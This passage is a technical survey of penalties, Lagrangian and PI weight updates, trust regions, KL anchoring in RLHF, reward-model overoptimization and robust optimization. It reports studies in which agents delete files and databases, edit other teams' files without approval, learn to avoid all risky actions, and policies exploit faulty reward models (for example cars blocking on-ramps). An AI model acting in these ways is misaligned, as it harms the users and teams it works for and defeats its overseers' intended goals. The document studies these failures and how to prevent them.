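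With an exact penalty, the controller breaks the limit only when it can't avoid doing so. *Fast Model Predictive Control with Soft Constraints* (Richards, 2013) credits this goal to *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000). The reactor would cool at full power, reaching 201°C after one minute and returning to its limit during the second. A quadratic penalty would also allow a permanent violation. If each extra degree earns $50 an hour and the penalty is (μ/2)ε² dollars an hour with μ = 100, the most profitable temperature is 200.5°C. Zeilinger and colleagues therefore add the two penalties. The linear part prevents small unnecessary violations, and the quadratic part lets engineers discourage large ones in particular.

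Speed is one reason to give up exactness. Richards replaced the kink with a smooth curve that a fast solver can handle, and acknowledged that this loses the guarantee. With that paper's sharpness setting, the workshop would end with 2.93 hours of upkeep at a weight of 1.5 and 3.22 at a weight of 10, so the error can fall on either side of the limit. In simulations of a simple moving mass, the smooth version controlled it well with five solver iterations per step, while the version with slack variables failed to converge with seven or fewer.

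Softening can also remove the guarantee of stability, the guarantee that the plant will settle at its target. The standard proof requires each plan to end in a region from which a simple backup controller could take over. If engineers soften that requirement as well, a plan can end where the backup controller doesn't work, and the proof fails. Zeilinger and colleagues restore the guarantee by enlarging the final region only as far as the limits on the inputs allow. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* warns that hard limits can also cause instability, and notes that engineers usually find the right degree of softening by trial and error.

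### The case against fixed weights

People who train neural networks mostly use penalties with a fixed weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position*, since revised, that this is the wrong default whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. They are criticizing penalties on the very quantity that the requirement restricts.

Their first argument is that the right weight may not exist. Suppose the problem is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. Since the cosine falls as x rises, the solution is the largest angle allowed, 30 degrees, where the cosine is 0.87. The penalized version minimizes

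cos x + c sin x.

For any c below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0 degrees, where the sine is 0 and the cosine is at its maximum. No value of c puts the minimum at 30 degrees, and even 0.58, the correct multiplier for the constrained problem, puts it at 90.

The curve of cos x + c sin x bulges upwards between its ends, so its lowest point is always at one end, by the same geometry that puts the maximum of a convex function at a corner. Ramirez and colleagues also prove that when the objective and the constraints are convex, setting the weight equal to the multiplier makes the constrained solution one of the minimizers. This guarantee can be weak, because there may be many minimizers. In the workshop, this weight is λ = 1, at which three hours of upkeep ties with all other levels from zero to five.

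A penalty on the violation does solve the example, since minimizing cos x + c·max(0, sin x − 0.5) gives exactly 30 degrees if c is above 1.73. Between 0.58 and 1.73, 30 degrees is better than any nearby angle, but 90 degrees is better still. So when a problem is not convex, a weight above the multiplier may make the constrained solution only a local optimum.

Their second argument is about how much work it takes to find a penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits using at most 50 per cent of its connections, with a penalty on the share in use. They began with one penalty weight that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tried a value between the closest too-low and too-high weights.

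| Training run | Weight | Connections in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven runs to come within one percentage point of the target, and the last run was slightly over the limit. For a large model, each run could be very expensive. But the second run already met the requirement. Training accuracy was at least 99.96 per cent in all seven runs, so they don't show the loss of performance that the paper says such an overshoot causes. The search was worth its cost only if the designer needed to be close to 50 per cent.

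In a second experiment, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70 per cent to one of two classes. Of 20 fixed penalty weights between 0 and 100, the 14 smallest left the average near 50 per cent, and the other six raised it to 75 per cent or higher. Of those six, the one closest to the target gave an accuracy of 74 per cent. A method that adjusted the weight during training reached the 70 per cent target with an accuracy of 84 per cent. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight. In the successful runs, the adjusted weight settled at 1.83, between two of the fixed values they had tried, 1 and 2.15.

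They also argue that fixed weights weaken accountability. With a constraint, anyone can compare the trained model with the stated limit. An auditor can't tell from a weight of 0.221 that the designer wanted half the connections removed, and training may produce a model that breaks this requirement without any sign of it. A team that records the limit separately can still check the model against it, so this objection matters most when the weight is the only record of what the designer wanted.

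Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a soft preference, or a quantity for which nobody can name a sensible threshold, and that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model which meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data. Penalties have that last weakness too. Upkeep is an awkward case for their rule because the designer values every hour of it and has no natural threshold.

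### Adjusting the weight by feedback

The method that found the weight of 1.83 is the *Lagrangian approach*, which treats the weight as something to learn. For the workshop's limit of three hours, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(3 − b)),

where η is a step size. The weight rises while upkeep is short and falls while there is upkeep to spare. If the process settles with the constraint active, λ has reached the multiplier, so nobody has to guess it. In the classification experiment, 15 of 20 step sizes reached the target. The other five were the smallest, including one of zero, which could never have moved the weight. The adjustment added about 5 per cent to the training time there and under 2 per cent in the experiment with digits.

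Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this update as *integral control*, a standard method in control engineering, because the weight is proportional to the sum of all past errors. Integral control commonly overshoots because the sum grows large during a long violation and stays large for a while after the violation ends.

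Suppose the workshop starts with five hours of upkeep and a weight of zero. Each day upkeep changes by 0.1(λ − 1) hours, and the weight changes by 0.1 for each hour of error. Upkeep falls to three hours after 20 days, but the weight is still zero, so upkeep keeps falling until the weight reaches 1, at about two hours. When upkeep returns to three, the weight is about 2, so upkeep keeps rising to four. The cycle then repeats about every two months, and the swings don't get smaller.

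Adding a response to the change in the error fixes this:

λ ← max(0, λ + κᵢeₜ + κₚ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)),

where eₜ is the current error, 3 − b in the workshop, and κᵢ and κₚ set the strength of the two responses. Summed over time, the first response is proportional to the accumulated error and the second to the current one, so engineers call it a proportional-integral, or PI, controller. With κᵢ = 0.1 and κₚ = 2, the weight starts to rise as soon as upkeep starts to fall. Upkeep then approaches three hours without dropping below it and is within about four minutes of it by day 50.

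In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) developed a version that can also smooth the error over time. On a classification problem, they compared it with common ways of speeding up gradient methods, after tuning each one, and only theirs converged to the correct multipliers. They also explained that a simpler remedy, resetting the weight to zero once the constraint holds, is unreliable because training estimates the error from samples, and a lucky sample can trigger the reset too early.

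The PI update also solves the problem with the cosine and the sine, on which the plain update fails to converge. With it, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct angle at every limit they tested. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) explains why by proving that PI updates are equivalent to a classical method that combines an adjustable weight with a quadratic penalty on the violation. In the workshop, that method starts with λ = 0 and, for example, μ = 1, which leaves upkeep one hour short. It then adds μ times the shortfall to λ, making it 1, and the next solution is exactly three hours. The quadratic penalty steadies the process, and λ removes the shortfall that the penalty alone would leave. The equivalence holds only when training alternates single gradient steps with updates of the weight, as is common for neural networks.

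An adjustable weight doesn't guarantee that the agent meets its limit. The three Lagrangian algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested on the easiest navigation task averaged about twice their limit. Even when the method works, the agent may break the limit many times while the weight is still settling. These violations matter much more if the agent learns while deployed than if it learns in a simulator.

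### Penalties on named harms in language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents can penalize harms they can name, such as deleting someone's files. Impact regularizers, a separate proposal, penalize effects that nobody has listed. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained agents with a fixed penalty of the first kind. A program checks each action against explicit rules and subtracts the penalty when the action breaks one. The agent still earns its ordinary reward for completing the task.

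In one test, a small four-billion-parameter model issued commands to a real computer system inside a container, where it could erase directories or delete databases. The results below are averages over five training runs.

| | Reward for the outcome only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |

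The penalty reduced destructive actions almost sixfold without making the agent do less. The difference in completed tasks is within the variation between runs. But the model could rarely complete these tasks, so the test provides little evidence of how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success. On simpler artificial tasks, which the agents could complete, Li and Shi report almost no violations and a high success rate. Their full method also rewards the permitted action and begins with a few scripted demonstrations. Without those additions, the penalty did not reliably produce agents that were both compliant and successful.

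A penalty with no reward for the outcome fails completely. When Li and Shi trained a larger model to prove theorems using only a penalty for errors, it stopped making useful attempts in all three runs. Doing nothing is also a corner solution, and it is the optimum when every term in the objective penalizes acting. An agent handling customer service for a simulated airline behaved similarly even with a reward for the outcome. General rules such as "confirm before calling" had little to do with what the customer wanted, and the agent learned to avoid the risky calls altogether.

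Li and Shi also replaced the rule-checking program with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken a rule. The model caught every violation but raised false alarms in about 6 per cent of its reports. Training with the model's judgement left 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 when training with the program.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a penalty without any training. Two agents worked on separate tasks in the same codebase, and each could edit only its own files. One agent's tasks required changes to the other's files, and a reviewer was supposed to approve such changes. When the reviewer became unavailable, the owner of the files often made the change anyway, which the researchers call a *favor*. In the tasks used for this test, the obvious way to do the favor broke an absent team's software, but there was always a safe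 way to do it.

The penalty was a scoring rule in the agents' instructions. Each agent earned 10 points for every test its own work passed and lost 10 for every failed test belonging to an absent team. The share of tasks with a favor fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the share of favors that did harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. Over 200 tasks, harmful favors fell from 68 to 34, while harmless ones rose from 87 to 107. Most of the improvement therefore came from safer help, although the agents also became more cautious. In one case, an owner had made a harmless change to how long a service kept its logs. Under the penalty, the owner approved the same proposal but left the file alone.

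It is unclear how much the charge itself contributed, because the agents also received a running record of their penalties. In other runs, Choudhury and colleagues reported the damage to the agents without penalizing them. The harmful share fell to between 20.7 and 25.5 per cent, and favors became more common. These reports were more detailed than the penalty record, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the owner of the files earned nothing from a favor, so any charge should have deterred favors that the owner recognized as harmful. The remaining harm probably had more to do with what the agents failed to foresee than with too small a weight. The study tried only one weight, on one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

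Choudhury and colleagues also tried a strict rule that agents make only the changes their own task needed. In a test that mixed risky and harmless requests, the rule ended all favors. The owners still completed their own work, but the agents that depended on them completed none of their tasks.

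## Trust regions and limits on how far a policy may move

Penalties and constraints protect only the quantities that someone has named. A designer can also restrain an optimizer without naming them, by limiting how far it moves before someone measures the result. The standard engineering version is the *trust-region method*, in which the optimizer relies on an approximate model of the objective only near the current point.

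### The classical algorithm

Rieussec and Bastin (2026), in *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I*, set out the basic method, which they trace to Levenberg and Marquardt. They write it for minimization. For a maximum, the steps are:

1. Build a simple model of the objective around the current point, with the same value and slope as the objective there.
2. Find a step that improves the model enough and stays within a radius Δ of the current point.
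3. Evaluate the real objective at the proposed point, and divide the actual gain by the gain the model predicted. Call this ratio ρ.
4. Move to the new point if ρ reaches a threshold η. Otherwise stay put.
5. Shrink the radius if the prediction was poor, or enlarge it if the prediction was good. Then start again, with the region centred on the current point.

Suppose the workshop uses all ten of its hours, 2 on output and 8 on upkeep, and the optimizer can evaluate the true objective, √a + √b. Its model is a straight line that matches the objective's slope at the current point. The optimizer accepts a step if ρ is at least 0.1, halves the radius if ρ is below 0.25, and doubles it if ρ is above 0.75. The radius starts at 8 hours.

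| Output now | Radius | Proposed output | Predicted gain | Actual gain | ρ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 1.41 | −1.08 | −0.76 | Reject, halve radius |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.29 | Accept |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.18 | −0.21 | −1.13 | Reject, halve radius |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Reject, halve radius |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Accept |

The algorithm stops at five hours, where the slope is zero. This is the true optimum. The first point it proposed was the corner with no upkeep. The model predicted a large gain there, and only evaluating the real objective showed the loss.

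Some versions set η to zero and accept any improvement, however small. Rieussec and Bastin note that this weakens the guarantee and cite an example in which such a method cycles forever among three points, two of which are not local solutions. The rule for changing the radius matters less, since Rieussec and Bastin show that five quite different families of rules all drive the slope of the real objective to zero, under mild conditions on the radius and on the curvature of the model.

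### Small steps with and without a check

The workshop's designer has only the proxy a, whose slope is wrong because it ignores upkeep. Suppose an optimizer follows this proxy from (2, 5) in one-hour steps, and after each step someone evaluates the true objective and undoes the step if the objective got worse.

| Output, upkeep | True objective | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 3.65 | Start |
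| (3, 5) | 3.97 | Accept |
| (4, 5) | 4.24 | Accept |
| (5, 5) | 4.47 | Accept |
| (6, 4) | 4.45 | Reject |

Smaller steps from (5, 5) also fail the check, so the optimizer stops there. Without the check, it continues in one-hour steps through (6, 4) and (7, 3) to (10, 0), where the true objective is 3.16. With only a limit on step size, the optimizer still reaches the corner, in eight steps instead of one.

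The check prevents losses, but it doesn't identify what the proxy is missing. If the workshop had started with only three hours of upkeep, the process would have stopped at (7, 3), worth 4.38, because adding upkeep never raises the proxy. The check also has to cover upkeep, since an inspector who looked only at output would approve every step to (10, 0).

### Revising the proxy as the robot works

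Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which limited movement and regular human attention guarantee improvement. In this part of their model, the person can replace the robot's proxy or switch the robot off at fixed intervals. They assume that utility is concave and the resource constraint convex, so trade-offs get worse as one attribute grows at the expense of others.

That is not enough on its own, because a robot could destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits in exchange for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe plan with such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only when the resources are needed for an included one.

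Under Theorem 3, the person ranks attributes by sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource, and includes the top J in the proxy. The proxy values these attributes as the true objective would if all the others stayed at their current levels. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficient change that raises the proxy then also raises true utility, because each unit of resource that is moved goes from an attribute where it adds less utility to one where it adds more. For a small move, this gain is proportional to the distance, while the error from changing sensitivities grows only with the square of the distance.

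*Proposition 4* turns this into a procedure. If the robot's speed multiplied by the time between reviews is smaller than the neighbourhood, utility rises throughout, and the person can choose a new proxy at each review. In the workshop, with one attribute per proxy, output is the right proxy until (5, 5), but the neighbourhood shrinks as the robot approaches that point. At (4.8, 5.2), the robot still raises utility if it shifts less than 0.4 hours to output between reviews, but shifting a full hour takes it to (5.8, 4.2) and lowers utility slightly.

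The guarantee ends when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, which may happen far from the optimum. Suppose the workshop also trains its staff, valued in the same way, and spends 2 hours on output, 2 on upkeep and 6 on training, for a total value of 5.28. Output and upkeep are now equally sensitive. A robot told to raise output could take an hour from upkeep, which would lower the total value to 5.18. Dividing the time equally among the three activities would raise it to 5.48.

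Proposition 5 closes this gap by having the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant. The person mentions the most and least sensitive attributes, and repeats this at each review. With upkeep fixed, the robot moves two hours from training to output, for a total of 5.41. At the next review upkeep is the most sensitive, and further trades bring all three towards the true optimum of 3.33 hours each.

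These results depend on a person who knows the true sensitivities, including those of attributes that the proxy omits. Ranking a few trade-offs at the present state is easier than writing down a complete objective, which requires valuing every possible state, but a person can't rank an attribute they have never thought of, such as upkeep.

### Trust regions for learning agents

An agent learns from experience that it collects with its current policy. That experience is a poor guide to a very different policy, which would visit other states. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, dealt with this by estimating a new policy's return as if it visited states as often as the old one. The estimate, L, has the right value and slope at the old policy, as a classical model should. They proved that

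return of new policy ≥ L(new) − C·D_max, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the most by which any action's value differs from the policy's average in that state. D_max is the largest *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two policies in any state. For distributions P and Q, this divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

measured in units called nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as P favours outcomes that are rare under Q.

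An agent that maximizes the right-hand side at every update never lowers its return. But with γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε, which allows only tiny steps. Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence between successive policies. The resulting algorithm, TRPO, gives up the guarantee but usually still improves steadily. Its 2017 successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a penalty or *clipping* instead (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in a single update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the source of the CPO algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming tested, extends the trust region to agents with a cost budget.

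The expected return, which Schulman and colleagues call "the true objective", is computed from whatever reward the designer supplied. If the reward depends only on output, TRPO will take the workshop to (10, 0) in small, reliable steps.

### Tying a language model to a reference policy

Developers of language models also use KL divergence to limit the damage from a faulty reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer. The language model, which is the policy π, then trains to maximize

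E[r̂(y)] − β·D(π‖π_ref),

where r̂(y) is the reward model's score for response y, and the reference policy π_ref is usually the language model as it was before this stage. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formula to control theory and credits Ziegler and colleagues with bringing it to language models in 2019. The best policy has the form

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β).

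An entropy bonus leads to a similar exponential, but raising its weight moves the policy towards random choice, whereas raising β moves it back towards the reference policy, which at least produces sensible text.

Suppose the reference policy produces some nonsensical response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above everything else. With β = 1, the exponential multiplies its odds by about 22,000, and the response appears 2.2 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, it appears 99.8 per cent of the time. The right β depends on the size of the reward model's worst errors, which are hard to find in advance.

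The KL term only partly resembles a classical trust region, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a trust-region penalty. A classical trust region moves with the optimizer, and its radius depends on how accurate the last prediction was. The KL term limits how far the policy moves from a reference policy that usually stays fixed throughout training, and nobody compares the predicted gain with a gain in what people want.

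### How true reward rises and falls with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves further from its starting point. Paying people to judge every response would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its "gold" scores as the truth and used its preferences to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

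Gao and colleagues optimized against these proxies by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty weight). Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

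Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty helped surprisingly little. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same distance from the initial policy, so the penalty acted like early stopping, and it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for a similar improvement. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too tight or too loose for another.

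Some later methods train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimize, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits their results well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score.

How large should the KL budget be, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

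√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further can't bring more true reward and risks overoptimization. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra budget, and 500 times as much data raises the attainable gain by about 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak score, while M explained only 57.1 per cent. But log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence that the peak score grows slowly with data is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so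 a budget from their formula is a starting point, and only fresh human judgements can show whether a trained model has passed its peak.

### When a small KL divergence permits a large error

A KL limit keeps a policy close to the reference, but the policy can still exploit the reward model a great deal if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

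Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy. One response in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1 per cent of the time adds at least 10 to its average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Only one response in a billion billion has an error above a million, but a policy that produces these once in 100,000 responses gains the same 10 points at about 0.0003 nats. With ever larger and rarer errors, a policy's average score can rise without limit while its divergence tends to zero. Nearly all its responses are unchanged, so people get no more of what they want. If the errors had followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 would have required a divergence of at least 50 nats.

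The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not reach them, because a search that samples responses would have little chance of finding an error that occurs once in a billion billion samples. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets true utility grow without limit. They doubt that the errors are independent in practice.

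They also found that scores from two open reward models appeared light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They then searched for text that would fool the larger model. A policy that produced the best example 1 per cent of the time would have diverged from the reference policy by over 13 nats and raised its average score by about 0.02. The attack would therefore have gained little against these models, but the test covered only scores, not errors, and a later reward source might have heavier tails. Capping the reward removes the problem because a bounded score has no extreme values.

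### Limiting where a policy goes

The usual KL term measures how much two policies' actions differ in each state. Over many steps, small differences in action can add up to a very different outcome. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a simulated controller that gives insulin to diabetic patients. Its proxy reward emphasizes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly smaller doses is close to the reference policy in every state, yet over time it takes patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

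Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL with the *chi-squared divergence*, the average under the new policy of

μ_new/μ_ref − 1,

where μ is the occupancy. KL averages only the logarithm of this ratio, so it charges much less for behaviour that is extremely rare under the reference policy. The two policies that exploited heavy-tailed errors at under 0.2 nats have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million. Errors with infinite variance would defeat the chi-squared limit too.

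Their main theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r under the reference policy. With each gain measured in standard deviations of its own reward under that policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r)·(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

If r is 0.9, a policy that gains 1 on the proxy at a divergence of 1 must gain at least 0.63 in true reward. At a divergence of 10, the bound falls to −0.42, so it no longer guarantees an improvement. A designer with a good estimate of r can compute this bound without measuring the new policy's true reward. This makes the bound closer to a trust-region check than a KL budget is, although it relies on a correlation measured before training.

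The experiments used rewards with known faults. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and without regularization the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that the motorway ran freely. In the results below, higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
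| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared on occupancies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Every kind of regularization prevented the disasters in these three tasks. For blood glucose, only limits on occupancies improved on the reference policy. The chi-squared version of these limits recovered most of the possible gain in that task but little in the pandemic task. These results use the best of several penalty weights, which would be harder for a designer to identify without the true reward.

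For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, limits on actions and on occupancies are equivalent, and Laidlaw and colleagues found only a small advantage for chi-squared over KL. The distinction between actions and occupancies matters more for language-model agents that take many actions in a row.

### Moving the anchor or dropping it

Some developers have stopped using the KL term, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues improved a model's reasoning with PPO and rule-based rewards but without a KL term. Yu and colleagues removed the term from training on long chains of reasoning because they saw no need to suppress a large divergence that supports better reasoning.

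The anchor is less necessary when the reward comes from a rule that checks answers to mathematics problems, because such a rule is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. But the anchor also preserves abilities and habits that the rule doesn't score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* warns that when β is zero, the objective no longer refers to the original model, which risks *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities during new training.

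The paper that cites the two projects also objects to the KL term in principle. It argues that the term only shrinks the region in which the policy maximizes a faulty proxy, which makes it a "last-resort hedge" that leaves the fault in place. That is fair, but the term is still worth having when nobody knows where the proxy is wrong.

A fixed anchor can also obstruct learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Training the model with REINFORCE, the simple method on which PPO builds, steadily raises the average reward, but the probability of the best response falls almost to zero because other fairly good responses gain at its expense. Recovery can take exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the fall, because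 the penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the optimum, and a weak penalty counteracts the fall only after most of it has happened.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to reset the reference to the latest policy at intervals, which allows a strong penalty within each round. They cite DeepSeek's models as an example of training that already does this. Resetting restores the classical algorithm's re-centring but not its check, because Huang and colleagues measure progress by the given reward. If each round reaches its exact optimum, k rounds with weight β give the same result as one round with weight β/k. In the earlier example, one round with β = 1 produced the nonsensical response 2.2 per cent of the time. A second round, anchored to the first round's result, would produce it 99.8 per cent of the time.

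Resets are safer if people judge the new policy's responses before each round and the developers retrain the reward model on those judgements. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate that covering a distance d in k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. They did not test the estimate, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds. Fresh judgements are also expensive. Their reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so a developer can afford far fewer checked rounds than the hundreds of updates in an ordinary training run.

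## Robust optimization against errors and omissions

A trust region helps when someone can measure the result after each step, but designers often have to commit to a plan while some of its data are still uncertain. *Robust optimization* selects the plan with the best guaranteed result over an *uncertainty set*, the range of data or objectives that the designer considers possible. Engineers developed it to protect plans from errors in data, and researchers now apply it to agents' rewards too.

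### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An optimizer chooses the option with the highest estimated value, so an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high. This is how Dantzig's program selected vinegar from 500 foods. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that we should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased (right on average).

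In a simple example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who takes it at face value will be disappointed by that much on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that with 30 options, the average disappointment is about twice the standard deviation.

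The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07, and the best option has the highest estimate 98 per cent of the time. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader found an error in their simulation, which had led the original article to give 0.22 instead of 0.54.

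A disappointing result does not necessarily mean the decision was bad. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. Decisions get worse when some estimates are less reliable than others, because unreliable estimates are more often extreme. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves unreliable estimates further.

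Suppose the true values of a company's projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Project A is estimated at 1.5, with a standard error of 0.5, and project B at 2, with a standard error of 1. Corrected for this uncertainty, the estimates are 1.2 for A and 1.0 for B, so A is the better choice.

Richard Michaud had made a similar point about investment in 1989, when he called portfolio optimizers "estimation-error maximizers". They put the most money into securities whose estimated returns are too high or whose estimated risks are too low.

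### Ninety linear programs

An error in a constraint can make a plan impossible to carry out, not just less beneficial than expected. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection for testing optimization software. They solved each problem with the data as given, then slightly changed the coefficients that looked like measurements, such as 15.79081, and checked whether the solution still satisfied the constraints. With changes of 0.01 per cent, the solutions to 13 of the 90 problems could break some constraint by more than half of its required value.

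The best-known case is a constraint in a problem called PILOT4, which requires a certain sum to be at least 23.4. At the optimum the constraint is active. The sum there consists of one positive term of 104,958 and seven negative terms that add up to 104,935. Errors of 0.1 per cent in the negative terms can therefore lower the sum by 105, which is about 450 per cent of the 23.4 required. With independent random errors of up to 0.1 per cent, the average violation was 125 per cent. (Random errors leave the constraint satisfied about half the time, so this is apparently an average over the other half.)

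The original problem did not penalize plans in which huge terms almost cancel, but other plans were nearly as good. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski required solutions to withstand every error of up to 0.1 per cent, the optimal value changed by less than 1 per cent in each of the 90 problems.

Robustness can worsen performance on paper by more than that. In a standard example from antenna design, engineers set the strengths of ten elements so that the combined beam is as close as possible to a target shape. The ordinary optimum has a largest gap of 0.059 on paper, which no real antenna would achieve. A design that tolerates errors of up to 1 per cent in the settings guarantees a gap of at most 0.0815, which is 39 per cent worse than that theoretical figure. But with such errors, the gap averages over 500 for the ordinary design and 0.078 for the robust one.

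### The robust counterpart

Suppose a problem has the constraint

Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b,

where the coefficients aⱼ are uncertain. In the *robust counterpart* of the problem, the plan x has to satisfy this constraint for every set of coefficients in the uncertainty set. This makes sense if the designer must fix the plan before learning the data and cannot tolerate any violation. The guarantee says nothing about data outside the set.

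The simplest uncertainty set gives each coefficient its own interval, from āⱼ − âⱼ to āⱼ + âⱼ. That seems to require infinitely many constraints, but one is enough. When xⱼ is positive, the coefficient that makes the sum largest is āⱼ + âⱼ, and when xⱼ is negative, it is āⱼ − âⱼ. In both cases the term's largest value is āⱼxⱼ + âⱼ|xⱼ|. Since the coefficients vary independently, all the terms can be at their largest together, so the plan is safe exactly when

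Σⱼ āⱼxⱼ + Σⱼ âⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

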